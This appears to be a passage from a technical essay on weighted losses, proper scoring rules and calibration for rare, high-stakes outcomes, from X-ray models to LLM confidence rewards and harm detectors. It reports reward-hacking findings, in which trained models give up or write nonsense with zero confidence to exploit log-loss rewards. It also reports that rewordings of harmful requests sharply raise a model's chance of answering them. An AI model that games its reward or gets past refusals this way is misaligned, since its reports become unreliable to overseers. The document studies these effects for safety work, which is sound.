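Suppose a network gives a group of patients a 50% risk, and could learn a feature that splits them into two halves, with risks of 40% and 60%. With weights of 0.5 on both outcomes, using the feature lowers the average loss by 0.0101. With weights of 0.99 on the bad outcome and 0.01 on the good one, it lowers the loss by only 0.0004, because the weighted forecast was already 99% and the feature changes it to 98.5% for the lower-risk half and 99.3% for the higher-risk half.

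This doesn't hold for all risks. If the group's risk is 1% and the feature splits it into 0.5% and 1.5%, the loss falls by about 0.0007 under either set of weights. For a small distinction around a risk of p, the reward under the 99-to-1 weights is

$$\frac{0.0198}{0.01+0.98\,p}$$

times the reward under equal weights. The ratio is 1 at a risk of 1%, which is also the decision threshold. It falls to 0.04 at a risk of 50% and rises to almost 2 for very small risks. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive at extreme probabilities.

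Their explanation is therefore weakest for rare outcomes. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, so most images presumably had a risk well below 1%, where the two-outcome formula implies a stronger incentive. The harm may come from neglecting the other labels. With so much weight on pneumonia, telling the other diseases apart lowers the loss very little, so the network may fail to learn features that would also help it predict pneumonia. An earlier study by three of the four researchers fits this account. It treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found only small effects.

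### Fewer effective examples

Weights also make training depend more heavily on a few cases. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average, if the losses on individual examples vary by similar amounts. The X-ray network trained on about 64,000 images, of which about 190 showed pneumonia. If those 190 count 99 times each, the effective sample size is about 3,500. This is only a rough guide to how a network learns, but it suggests why the weighted runs might have done worse.

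Weighting the loss doesn't add information about rare outcomes. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 warehouse-years of records with 10 fires, and a model gives every warehouse the same forecast. Training with a weight of 49,999 on fires and then correcting the forecast for that weight gives an annual fire probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as ordinary training.

Weighting the losses causes trouble when the model can use other details about the warehouses. Suppose 10% of the warehouses are blue and, by coincidence, 3 of the 10 fires happened in blue ones. A coincidence at least that large has a 7% chance, so some are bound to occur among hundreds of details. Without the weights, giving blue warehouses their own forecast would lower the total log loss by only 1.5 nats, and a modest penalty on complexity would prevent it. With the weights, the same change lowers the loss by about 10,000 nats, or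 about 1,700 if the weights are rescaled to average 1. The penalty would then be too small to matter, and the model would forecast a higher risk of fire for blue warehouses.

### Calibration in clinical models and tree ensembles

When a disease is rare, medical researchers often balance their training data by duplicating cases, deleting some healthy patients' records, or generating artificial cases by blending real ones, a method called SMOTE. Duplicating cases has the same effect on the average loss as weighting them, so the formula for the best weighted forecast should apply.

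*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Balancing barely changed how well the models ranked patients by risk, and where it did, the ranking usually got worse. The typical Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

The error is close to what the formula predicts. In one dataset, 11.1% of patients with chest pain had obstructive coronary artery disease. Balancing the two groups multiplies the odds by 8, which adds 2.08 to the log odds, so a patient with a 10% risk would get a forecast of 47%. Andersen and colleagues measured the correction that each model's log odds needed. For logistic regression, this correction was 0.05 after ordinary training, −2.08 after duplicating cases and −2.12 after deleting healthy patients.

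Earlier simulations had similar results. According to Andersen and colleagues, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found in 2022 that balancing made logistic regression strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome without ranking patients any better. Carriero and colleagues reported in 2025 that this also happens with other kinds of model, and that standard recalibration didn't completely correct the overestimation.

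Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, also tested weighting the loss by class, using five public datasets and two methods that combine many decision trees. Average expected calibration error was 0.052 after ordinary training, 0.058 with class weights, 0.064 with duplicated cases and 0.186 after deleting examples of the common outcome. Liu attributes the harm to changing the data and recommends class weights when calibration matters.

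That conclusion seems too general, since weighting and duplicating are nearly the same operation and had similar results here. A more likely reason for the small effect is that one of the two methods grew its trees until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. If every training case at the end of a branch has the same outcome, each outcome's weighted share there is 0% or 100% whatever the weights are.

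The worst result was on a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, where deletion raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to having only about 50 training examples left, because another model trained on a balanced sample of that size did just as badly. But both training sets were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing.

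In Liu's tests, recalibrating the SMOTE models on separate data cut their error from 0.061 to 0.021, below that of ordinary training. A formula that only reverses the change in the odds did not help these models, probably because SMOTE's blending changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are.

### When weights stop working

Weighting the loss may end up having little effect on a network that can fit its training data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with loss weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs early in training, but there was no clear relationship after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained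 with different loss weights agreed on 82% of test pictures, while networks trained with the same loss weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%.

This happens because a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by making all its scores more extreme. If m measures how far an example is on the correct side, its loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight w changes that to

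$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as moving the example 5.5 units closer to the boundary. This shift matters when m is 3, but hardly at all when m is in the hundreds.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models. If a straight boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, whatever the weights. The weights affect only how quickly it gets there. If no straight boundary can separate the data, the weights change the solution it approaches.

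Whether the data are separable depends on the network as well as on the world. Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the pictures, so no rule could classify all new pictures correctly. The network memorised the wrong labels, and the loss weights still had little effect. A large network could memorise ten warehouse fires in the same way, even though fires are partly a matter of chance.

For language models, the effect of weighting probably depends mainly on the number of passes through the training data. In pretraining, a model is typically trained on most of its text only once and can't fit it perfectly, so weights should distort its forecasts about as much as the formula implies. The effect is less clear when a model is fine-tuned on a small set of examples. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, and the effect of the most extreme weights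 took more than 100 passes to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four. The strength of a weight would then depend partly on when training stops, which is unrelated to how serious a mistake is.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large internal weights, preserves part of the loss weights' effect by stopping the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the scores in this way. Byrd and Lipton leave open whether developers who want the loss weights to have an effect can set the strength of the L2 penalty, or decide when to stop training, in a principled way.

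### When weighting can help

Weights have a clearer purpose when a model is too simple to fit all of its data. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and weights determine where. Similarly, a small language model may keep a tenfold error about warehouse fires because correcting it would barely reduce plain log loss. With a large enough weight, the correction would reduce the loss more than using the same capacity elsewhere. A developer could give the same extra weight to every record about warehouses, with or without a fire, so that the true probability remains the best forecast.

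Rare cases also appear in few training steps. If 1 record in 10,000 describes a fire and each step uses 1,000 records, about 90% of steps include no fire. Weighting makes the occasional step with a fire much larger, which can make training unstable, whereas duplicating the fires spreads their influence over more steps. In the largest of the clinical datasets, with 3.7 million blood-glucose measurements, deleting common cases raised the chance that a random forest ranked a dangerously low reading above a normal one from 88% to 91%. But a second measure of ranking, which gives more importance to false alarms, fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118.

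Some systems output a decision instead of a forecast. If a language model tells the warehouse owner either "inspect" or "don't inspect" and always picks the more probable answer, its threshold for inspecting is 50%. Training with a weight of 99 on missed fires would lower the threshold to 1%. A developer could get the same result without retraining by adding ln 99, or about 4.6, to the score for "inspect" when the model answers. This is easy when there are only two possible answers, but much harder when a serious mistake could appear anywhere in a long response.

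### Air traffic control

In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) applied weights to a language model that gives this kind of long answer. The model reads an air traffic controller's instruction and lists its parts, such as the aircraft's call sign, the altitude and the heading. Confusing two altitudes can cause a collision, while getting the name of a control tower wrong usually matters less.

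Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,035 instructions, once with ordinary log loss and once with larger weights on the tokens for altitude, heading, runway and call sign. They tested both versions on 500 other instructions. Their main score ranges from 0 to 1 and weights mistakes by seriousness, based on ratings from 40 controllers. It is a weighted geometric mean, so one serious mistake brings it close to zero. In one example, a single wrong altitude reduced the score to 0.02, while a weighted arithmetic mean would have been 0.68.

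| Measure | Ordinary log loss | Weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score weighted by consequences | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| Unweighted accuracy on all parts (F1) | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| Instructions with every required part right | 39.6% | 58.4% |
| Headings recovered | 20.8% | 67.7% |

These are large gains, but the weights may not account for all of them. The weighted version trained for three passes through the data and the ordinary version for two. Unweighted accuracy also improved, which suggests that the extra pass helped, since weights alone should mostly shift accuracy toward the critical parts. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two other models with weights and got similar scores, but didn't train ordinary versions for comparison.

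The weights in this task also distort the forecasts less than those in the X-ray experiments. Once the model has started to write an altitude, every possible altitude has the same weight, so the best forecast is still the true probability. The weights distort the forecast when the model chooses which kind of part to write next, because the weight then depends on which choice is correct. That should make the model too likely to label something as an altitude or a call sign.

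In a second task, the model judged whether a pilot had repeated an instruction correctly and, if not, how serious the error was. Here the weights depended directly on the outcome, with 2.0 for examples with several critical errors and 0.7 for correct repetitions. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B chose the right level of severity 90.6% of the time, up from 38.2%. It rated the danger too low in 8.3% of cases, down from 15.7%. No version was trained with ordinary log loss for comparison, so the gain could come entirely from the training examples rather than the weights.

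Chang and colleagues describe this as an improvement in "risk calibration", but they mean that the model picks the right severity label. They don't report whether its probabilities match observed frequencies, and the weights give some reason to expect a mismatch. If a pilot's reply has a 20% chance of containing several critical errors and an 80% chance of being correct, the forecast that minimizes the expected weighted loss puts the chance of those errors at 42%.

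## Scoring rules that include stakes and still reward honest probabilities

Outcome weighting multiplies the penalty by a factor that depends on what happened, so the forecast with the lowest expected penalty is no longer the true probability. Threshold weighting instead raises the penalty for errors around a probability at which someone would change a decision. It raises the penalties for overestimates and underestimates in a proportion that keeps the true probability optimal.

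### A score as a mix of decisions

Suppose someone takes a precaution whenever a forecast exceeds a threshold c. We can choose units so that a needless precaution costs c and a missed event costs 1 − c. For the warehouse owner, c is 1 in 50,000 and the unit is $50 million. As before, the precaution is cheaper on average exactly when the true probability p is above c.

Reporting p therefore leads to the cheaper choice whatever c is. The same holds if we add up the costs for many people with different thresholds, giving threshold c a weight w(c). The penalties for a forecast q are then

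$$S(q,1)=\int_q^1(1-c)\,w(c)\,dc,\qquad S(q,0)=\int_0^q c\,w(c)\,dc.$$

If the event happens, the scoring rule penalizes the forecaster for everyone with a threshold above q, because they took no precaution. If it doesn't happen, the rule penalizes the forecaster for everyone with a threshold below q, because they took an unnecessary precaution.

Every smooth proper score for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from added constants. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues trace a related result to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and a more general version to Mark Schervish in 1989. In 2005, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen used the weights to design losses for particular thresholds.

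The Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, while log loss gives a threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). Under log loss, the thresholds between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 have about as much total weight as those between 33% and 67%. Under the Brier score, the first range has about 1/220 as much total weight as the second.

### Putting the weight near 1 in 1,000

If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the excess penalty is

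$$\int_p^q (c-p)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

This is never negative, so the true probability remains the best forecast for any choice of weights. A developer who cares about a threshold of 1 in 1,000 could multiply the log-loss weight by 100 between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 and leave it unchanged elsewhere.

| True probability | Forecast | Excess log loss | Excess tailored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.00019 | 0.019 |
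| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 0.00031 | 0.031 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.154 | 0.154 |

Log loss penalizes the error about the 30% chance 800 times as heavily as understating the small risk by half, while the tailored score penalizes it only 8 times as heavily.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating the risk, as they can under outcome weighting. The rule adds a penalty of 137 if the event happens after a forecast of 1 in 2,000 or less, but it also adds 0.149 each time the event doesn't happen after a forecast of 1 in 500 or more.

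In training, however, the tailored score strengthens the gradient only when the model's forecast is already inside the chosen range. The slope with respect to the log odds is 100(q − p) inside that range but only q − p outside it, as in ordinary log loss. If a model starts at one in a million, its gradient is no larger than under log loss until its forecast rises to 1 in 2,000. A developer who doesn't know how far off the model is would need a wider range. Putting all the weight on a single threshold would be worse, because every forecast on the correct side would get the same score.

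### Telling the model what a mistake costs

Assistants usually give answers rather than probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues compare the usual tests to exams that give no credit for a blank. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proposes telling the model how the test scores mistakes. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

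$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 9 points for 90% and 99 points for 99%.

Exams have long penalized wrong answers. The paper adds the idea of putting the penalty in the prompt, so that the same model can guess in a trivia game and hold back when someone asks about the load limit of a lift. In February 2026, the paper tested this on four leading models of the time, using 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows average scores with a penalty of 1 point. For the last column, each model wrote two answers and declined to answer if it judged them inconsistent.

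| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Models also responded to being told that guesses carried no penalty. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions when the prompt included no scoring rule, but only 1.5% when told to make a best guess. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%.

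All four models in the table declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but their confidence was too high for them to decline often enough. Without the consistency check, each model's average score was negative at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so it would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers the model gave were right, even though the prompt had set 90% as the threshold for answering.

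This kind of test works less well at extreme thresholds. A threshold of 99.99% needs a penalty of 9,999 points, so one mistake would outweigh right answers to all the other 4,325 questions. The paper also concedes that people rarely specify a threshold when they ask a question.

### Rewarding answers and confidence together

Developers can also use a proper score as a training reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to write an answer followed by its confidence q in that answer. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward was

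$$y-(q-y)^2.$$

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs from many questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

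| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On other tasks, the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.21, which is still large. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

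The separate confidence model, trained on plain log loss, did nearly as well. Log loss was safe there because the model only judged answers that another model had already written. A single model that writes the answer and states the confidence can also improve its calibration by choosing an answer it knows is wrong.

### Rewards that invite wrong answers

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and the reward is the negative of the log loss on its stated confidence. An honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.69. If the model instead writes nonsense and states a confidence near zero, its reward is close to 0, the maximum. The Brier score alone has the same flaw, since the honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.25 and the nonsense answer again gets close to 0.

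Adding one point for a right answer fixes the problem for the Brier score but not for log loss. With that bonus, the expected reward under log loss for an honest attempt is

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever p is below about 65%. A model that earns this reward does best to give up on such questions. Doubling the Brier term creates a similar cutoff at 50%.

Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit these loopholes. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems and on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, and sorted the questions by difficulty. Their training algorithm left out the division by the standard deviation that causes overconfidence in GRPO. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly after training.

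| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Log loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and double Brier term | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and Brier term | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

On HotpotQA, the losses were proportionally worst on hard questions, where giving up is most advantageous. Some of the trained models responded "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That response is honest, and it might be the right one for some high-stakes uses. But the cutoffs of 65% and 50% are by-products of the formula, whereas a stated penalty lets someone choose the cutoff. The same log-loss reward did little damage on BigMath, and Tan and colleagues leave open when models will exploit the loophole.

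### How stated penalties and proper scores fit together

Their theory connects stated penalties with rewards like the one that Damani and colleagues used. Imagine entering the model in a separate quiz for every threshold t, with the penalty t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The model states one confidence c, which counts as answering in every quiz with a threshold below c and declining in the rest. If the quiz with threshold t has weight v(t), the total rewards for a right answer and a wrong answer are

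$$f(c)=\int_0^c v(t)\,dt,\qquad g(c)=-\int_0^c v(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt.$$

Tan and colleagues prove that if v is continuous and never negative, and the first integral is finite, then reporting an honest confidence maximizes the expected reward, and a better chance of being right never lowers it. If v is also positive everywhere, honesty is the only optimum, and any increase in the chance of being right raises the expected reward. Conversely, every smooth reward with the weaker pair of properties has this form, apart from added constants, provided the constant for right answers is at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

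Setting v(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the reward that Damani and colleagues used, which is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Log loss corresponds to v(t) = 1/t, whose integral from zero is infinite, so no finite bonus for right answers can make log loss safe at every confidence.

Setting a minimum confidence solves this. Tan and colleagues multiplied the log term by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which makes the reward safe for confidences above 1/203. Accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone. By the same calculation, a minimum of 1 in 10,000 would require a factor of about 0.11, so the infinite penalty need not rule out log loss in practice.

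### Choosing which way to err

The quiz weights v(t) also determine whether a reward penalizes overconfidence or underconfidence more. Dividing v(t) by 1 − t gives the decision weight w from before. If w is constant, as in the Brier score, the reward penalizes overstating a confidence as much as understating it by the same amount. If w rises as t approaches 100%, the reward penalizes overstating more.

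The Brier–log hybrid, one of the rewards from Tan and colleagues, gives an answer with stated confidence c a reward of c if it is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, so its decision weight is 1/(1 − c). If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, stating 90% instead of 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.039, while stating 70% lowers it by 0.019.

The measured biases mostly matched the theory's predictions. Models trained for correctness alone were the most overconfident, and overconfidence tended to shrink as the reward placed more weight on high thresholds. On BigMath, the models trained with the Brier term and the hybrid were both well calibrated. Qwen3-4B did not fit the pattern on DeepMath, which Tan and colleagues attribute to answers in an invalid format.

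The hybrid reduced accuracy on one dataset, the easy DeepMath problems, to 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for correctness-only training, even though its reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly. Weak incentives on hard questions may explain part of this. Raising the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.1 to the expected reward under correctness alone, 0.03 with the Brier term and only 0.016 with the hybrid. A reward can thus be highest when the model reports honest probabilities and tries to answer correctly, but still give it little incentive to improve on questions it usually gets wrong.

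### Training forecasts to be reliable in the tail

Weather forecasters have tried a more direct method. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to forecast UK wind speeds: simple statistical formulas, neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution, and generative models that produce samples. None gave tail-calibrated forecasts after training on an ordinary proper score, and more flexible models didn't solve the problem.

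One remedy was to add a weighted score to the ordinary one, such as a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that gives more weight to its Brier scores at high wind-speed thresholds. The score remains proper because the weights depend on the thresholds, not on the wind speed that occurred.

The other remedy was to penalise tail miscalibration itself:

$$\text{loss}=\bar S+\gamma\,\text{TMCB},$$

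where $\bar S$ is the average proper score, TMCB measures tail miscalibration and γ sets its importance. The penalty covers errors about both the frequency and the severity of winds above a chosen threshold.

Penalising tail miscalibration made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable, but forecasts overall became less accurate and less well calibrated. With unlimited data, the true distribution would minimise both parts of the loss. The trade-off arises because none of these models can represent that distribution exactly. Worse forecasts on ordinary days may be acceptable to a wind-farm operator planning for storms but not to an electricity trader.

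### When models have to judge the stakes themselves

Most people who ask an assistant a question don't state a penalty, so the model has to work out how much a mistake would matter. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15,000 questions. Half had answers, and the other half were ones a model should decline, for example because they contained a false premise.

Language models judged which mistakes would be most and least serious, and Lei and colleagues turned those judgements into a cost L for each question. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with a ranking from 25 people. A right answer or an appropriate refusal earns 1, a wrong answer loses L, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2. If a question has an answer, responding is worthwhile when the probability of being right is at least

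$$\frac{L-2}{L+1}.$$

This threshold is 73% for a cost of 10 and 97% for a cost of 100.

Lei and colleagues gave four models the questions alone, with a hint that they could refuse, or with an instruction to consider the risk of a mistake before answering. They didn't tell the models the penalties. The overall score runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best.

| Model | No instruction | Hint about refusing | Instruction to consider risk |
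|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

The simple hint did better than the instruction about risk for three of the four models. In a larger comparison of 20 models, all given the hint, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 61.7%. But Gemini had the higher overall score, 0.823 to 0.730, partly because it avoided more of the serious mistakes.

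Half of the questions should be refused, so a model can score well by spotting unanswerable questions without considering the penalty for a mistake. The results don't show how much any model raises its threshold for answering when that penalty is larger. They suggest, however, that a general reminder about risk is a poor substitute for telling the model the penalty.

### Why 1 in 10,000 is still difficult

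None of these methods supplies more examples of rare outcomes, and the Brier term gives almost no incentive to be accurate near 0% or 100%. If a model is right 99% of the time but states 99.99%, the Brier term lowers its expected reward by about 0.0001. The hybrid lowers it by 0.036, about 370 times as much. A developer who needs reliable probabilities near 0% or 100% would have to deliberately weight the scoring rule toward them, and might still need a few hundred checked answers to distinguish 99% from 99.99%.

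Another obstacle is that developers often ask for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their rewards with this format lead the model to state one of the two allowed values on either side of its true confidence. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, those values are 0% and 1%. Even a confidence floor of 1/203 is about 50 times too high. Asking for odds such as "1 in 10,000" would let the model express the right number, but it would still have to learn that number from the same few events.

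## Whether cost weights belong in safety training

Developers can account for the severity of a disaster in the loss that trains a system's forecasts, the reward that trains its behaviour, or the threshold for acting. The best place depends on what the system does. A harm detector outputs a probability, and a separate rule decides whether to block a message. An assistant responds without showing anyone a probability. An agent may consult its own risk estimate before it acts.

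### Detectors

A detector's cost weights naturally belong in its threshold. If allowing a harmful message is 999 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block every message with a probability of harm above 1 in 1,000. In the X-ray experiments by Autor and colleagues, applying the cost weights after training worked at least as well as training with them.

Many operators can't put a price on each mistake but can say how much harm they will tolerate. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, choose thresholds this way for models that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of text. The operator sets a limit on the false omission rate, which is the share of allowed messages that are harmful. If S is a message's score, Y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one, and the detector allows every score below τ, this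 rate is

$$R(\tau)=E[S\mid S<\tau]+E[Y-S\mid S<\tau].$$

The first term is the average score of the allowed messages, which is always below τ. The second is the average error in those scores, which is zero if the detector is perfectly calibrated. An operator with a calibrated detector and a limit of 5% can therefore set the threshold at 5%.

Real detectors are often miscalibrated on new data, so Messoudi and Mansar also tried choosing the threshold with labelled examples. One method picks the threshold that blocks the fewest harmless messages while staying within the limit on those examples. A stricter method, Learn Then Test, tests a fixed list of thresholds in order. For each one, it calculates the probability of seeing so few harmful messages among the allowed examples if the true rate were exactly at the limit. It stops when that probability exceeds 10%, and uses the highest threshold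 that passed.

The comparison of methods used 47 combinations of model and dataset, with six limits from 5% to 50%. The datasets covered content moderation, attacks on AI systems, unsafe agent behaviour and document filtering.

| How the threshold was chosen | Usable results (of 282) | Exceeded the limit | Largest excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the limit | 250 | 42.0% | 73.3 |
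| Best on labelled examples | 209 | 51.7% | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 3.5 |

Learn Then Test was the safest method, but at the 5% limit it found no acceptable threshold in 37 of the 47 combinations. In those cases, an operator would have to block every message. Its guarantee also holds only if future messages resemble the labelled ones.

Harmful cases made up 44% to 67% of the moderation and safety test sets, so the results are weak evidence about rare harms. If 1 message in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that allows everything has a false omission rate of 0.01%, which meets a 5% limit even though the detector misses every harmful message. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would be more useful, but approving a detector under it would take at least 230,000 allowed examples, even if none were harmful.

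An operator could instead limit the share of harmful messages that the detector misses. The operator can show with 90% confidence that it misses no more than 5% by testing it on only 45 harmful examples, provided that it catches them all and they are typical of the harmful messages it will receive. Deliberately collecting 45 such examples is much easier than waiting for them to turn up in ordinary traffic.

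### Estimating how often an assistant fails

An assistant's response is already an action, so there is no later threshold to adjust unless a detector screens the response. The developer has to use training to make harmful responses rare enough, and needs to know how rare they are.

Angell and colleagues make this practical for a single request by sampling from an unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference between the two versions. They create the unsafe version by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

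The chance that a model answers a harmful request depends heavily on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of answering one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording of that question, the chance was 19%. A developer who tested only the original would have underestimated the risk from the rewording by a factor of about 200,000.

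Wu and Hilton studied even rarer outputs. They gave small language models random strings of tokens and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs per setting, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

The most accurate methods searched for inputs that triggered the token, then corrected their estimates for the search. Another method split the model's final activations into two components, treated them as independent, and recombined the samples into billions of artificial activations, so it didn't need to find an input that triggered the token. This method was less accurate, but it might eventually help with failures that no search can find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody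 can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate comes from a search, this is essentially adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause failures and train on them. An estimate from the model's activations would provide a different training signal.

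### Scoring estimates when underestimates are worse

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

The Itakura–Saito loss is proper and depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the predicted probability q, so a tenfold error counts the same at 1 in a billion as at 1 in 100,000. The loss is 6.70 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.40 for a tenfold overestimate, whereas log loss penalizes the overestimate more.

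Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, generalise this with threshold weighting. They give each threshold c a weight of

$$w(c)=(c+\varepsilon)^{-a},$$

where a larger a puts more weight on small thresholds. The tiny constant ε keeps the penalty finite when an estimate is exactly zero, which happens when a search finds nothing. Several familiar scores have nearly this form for small probabilities. The last column divides the penalty for a tenfold underestimate by the penalty for a tenfold overestimate, with ε set to zero.

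| Value of a | Equivalent score | Underestimate penalty ÷ overestimate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brier score | 0.01 |
| 1 | Log loss | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | None of the above | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito loss | 4.8 |

A developer can therefore penalise underestimates more heavily and still reward honest estimates. Parulekar and Liu use the score to compare estimation methods, not to train language models, and the ranking depended on a. Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, much as a chance of 1 in a billion can be the product of nine chances of 1 in 10. With a = 1.5, it did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. With a = 2, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate.

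### From a small test to a large deployment

An assistant may receive billions of requests, far more than a developer can test. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten test queries most likely to produce a harmful response. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor, where p is the probability that the query produces the harmful response.

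Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a chance of 1 in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 100,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a factor of 0.83 for each tenfold increase in queries. Applying that factor twice more gives a −ln p of about 8.0 for 100,000 queries, or a chance of about 1 in 3,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

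The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. People who keep changing their requests to get around refusals would break that assumption. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one specific harmful text, rather than the probability of any response that would help someone make the substance.

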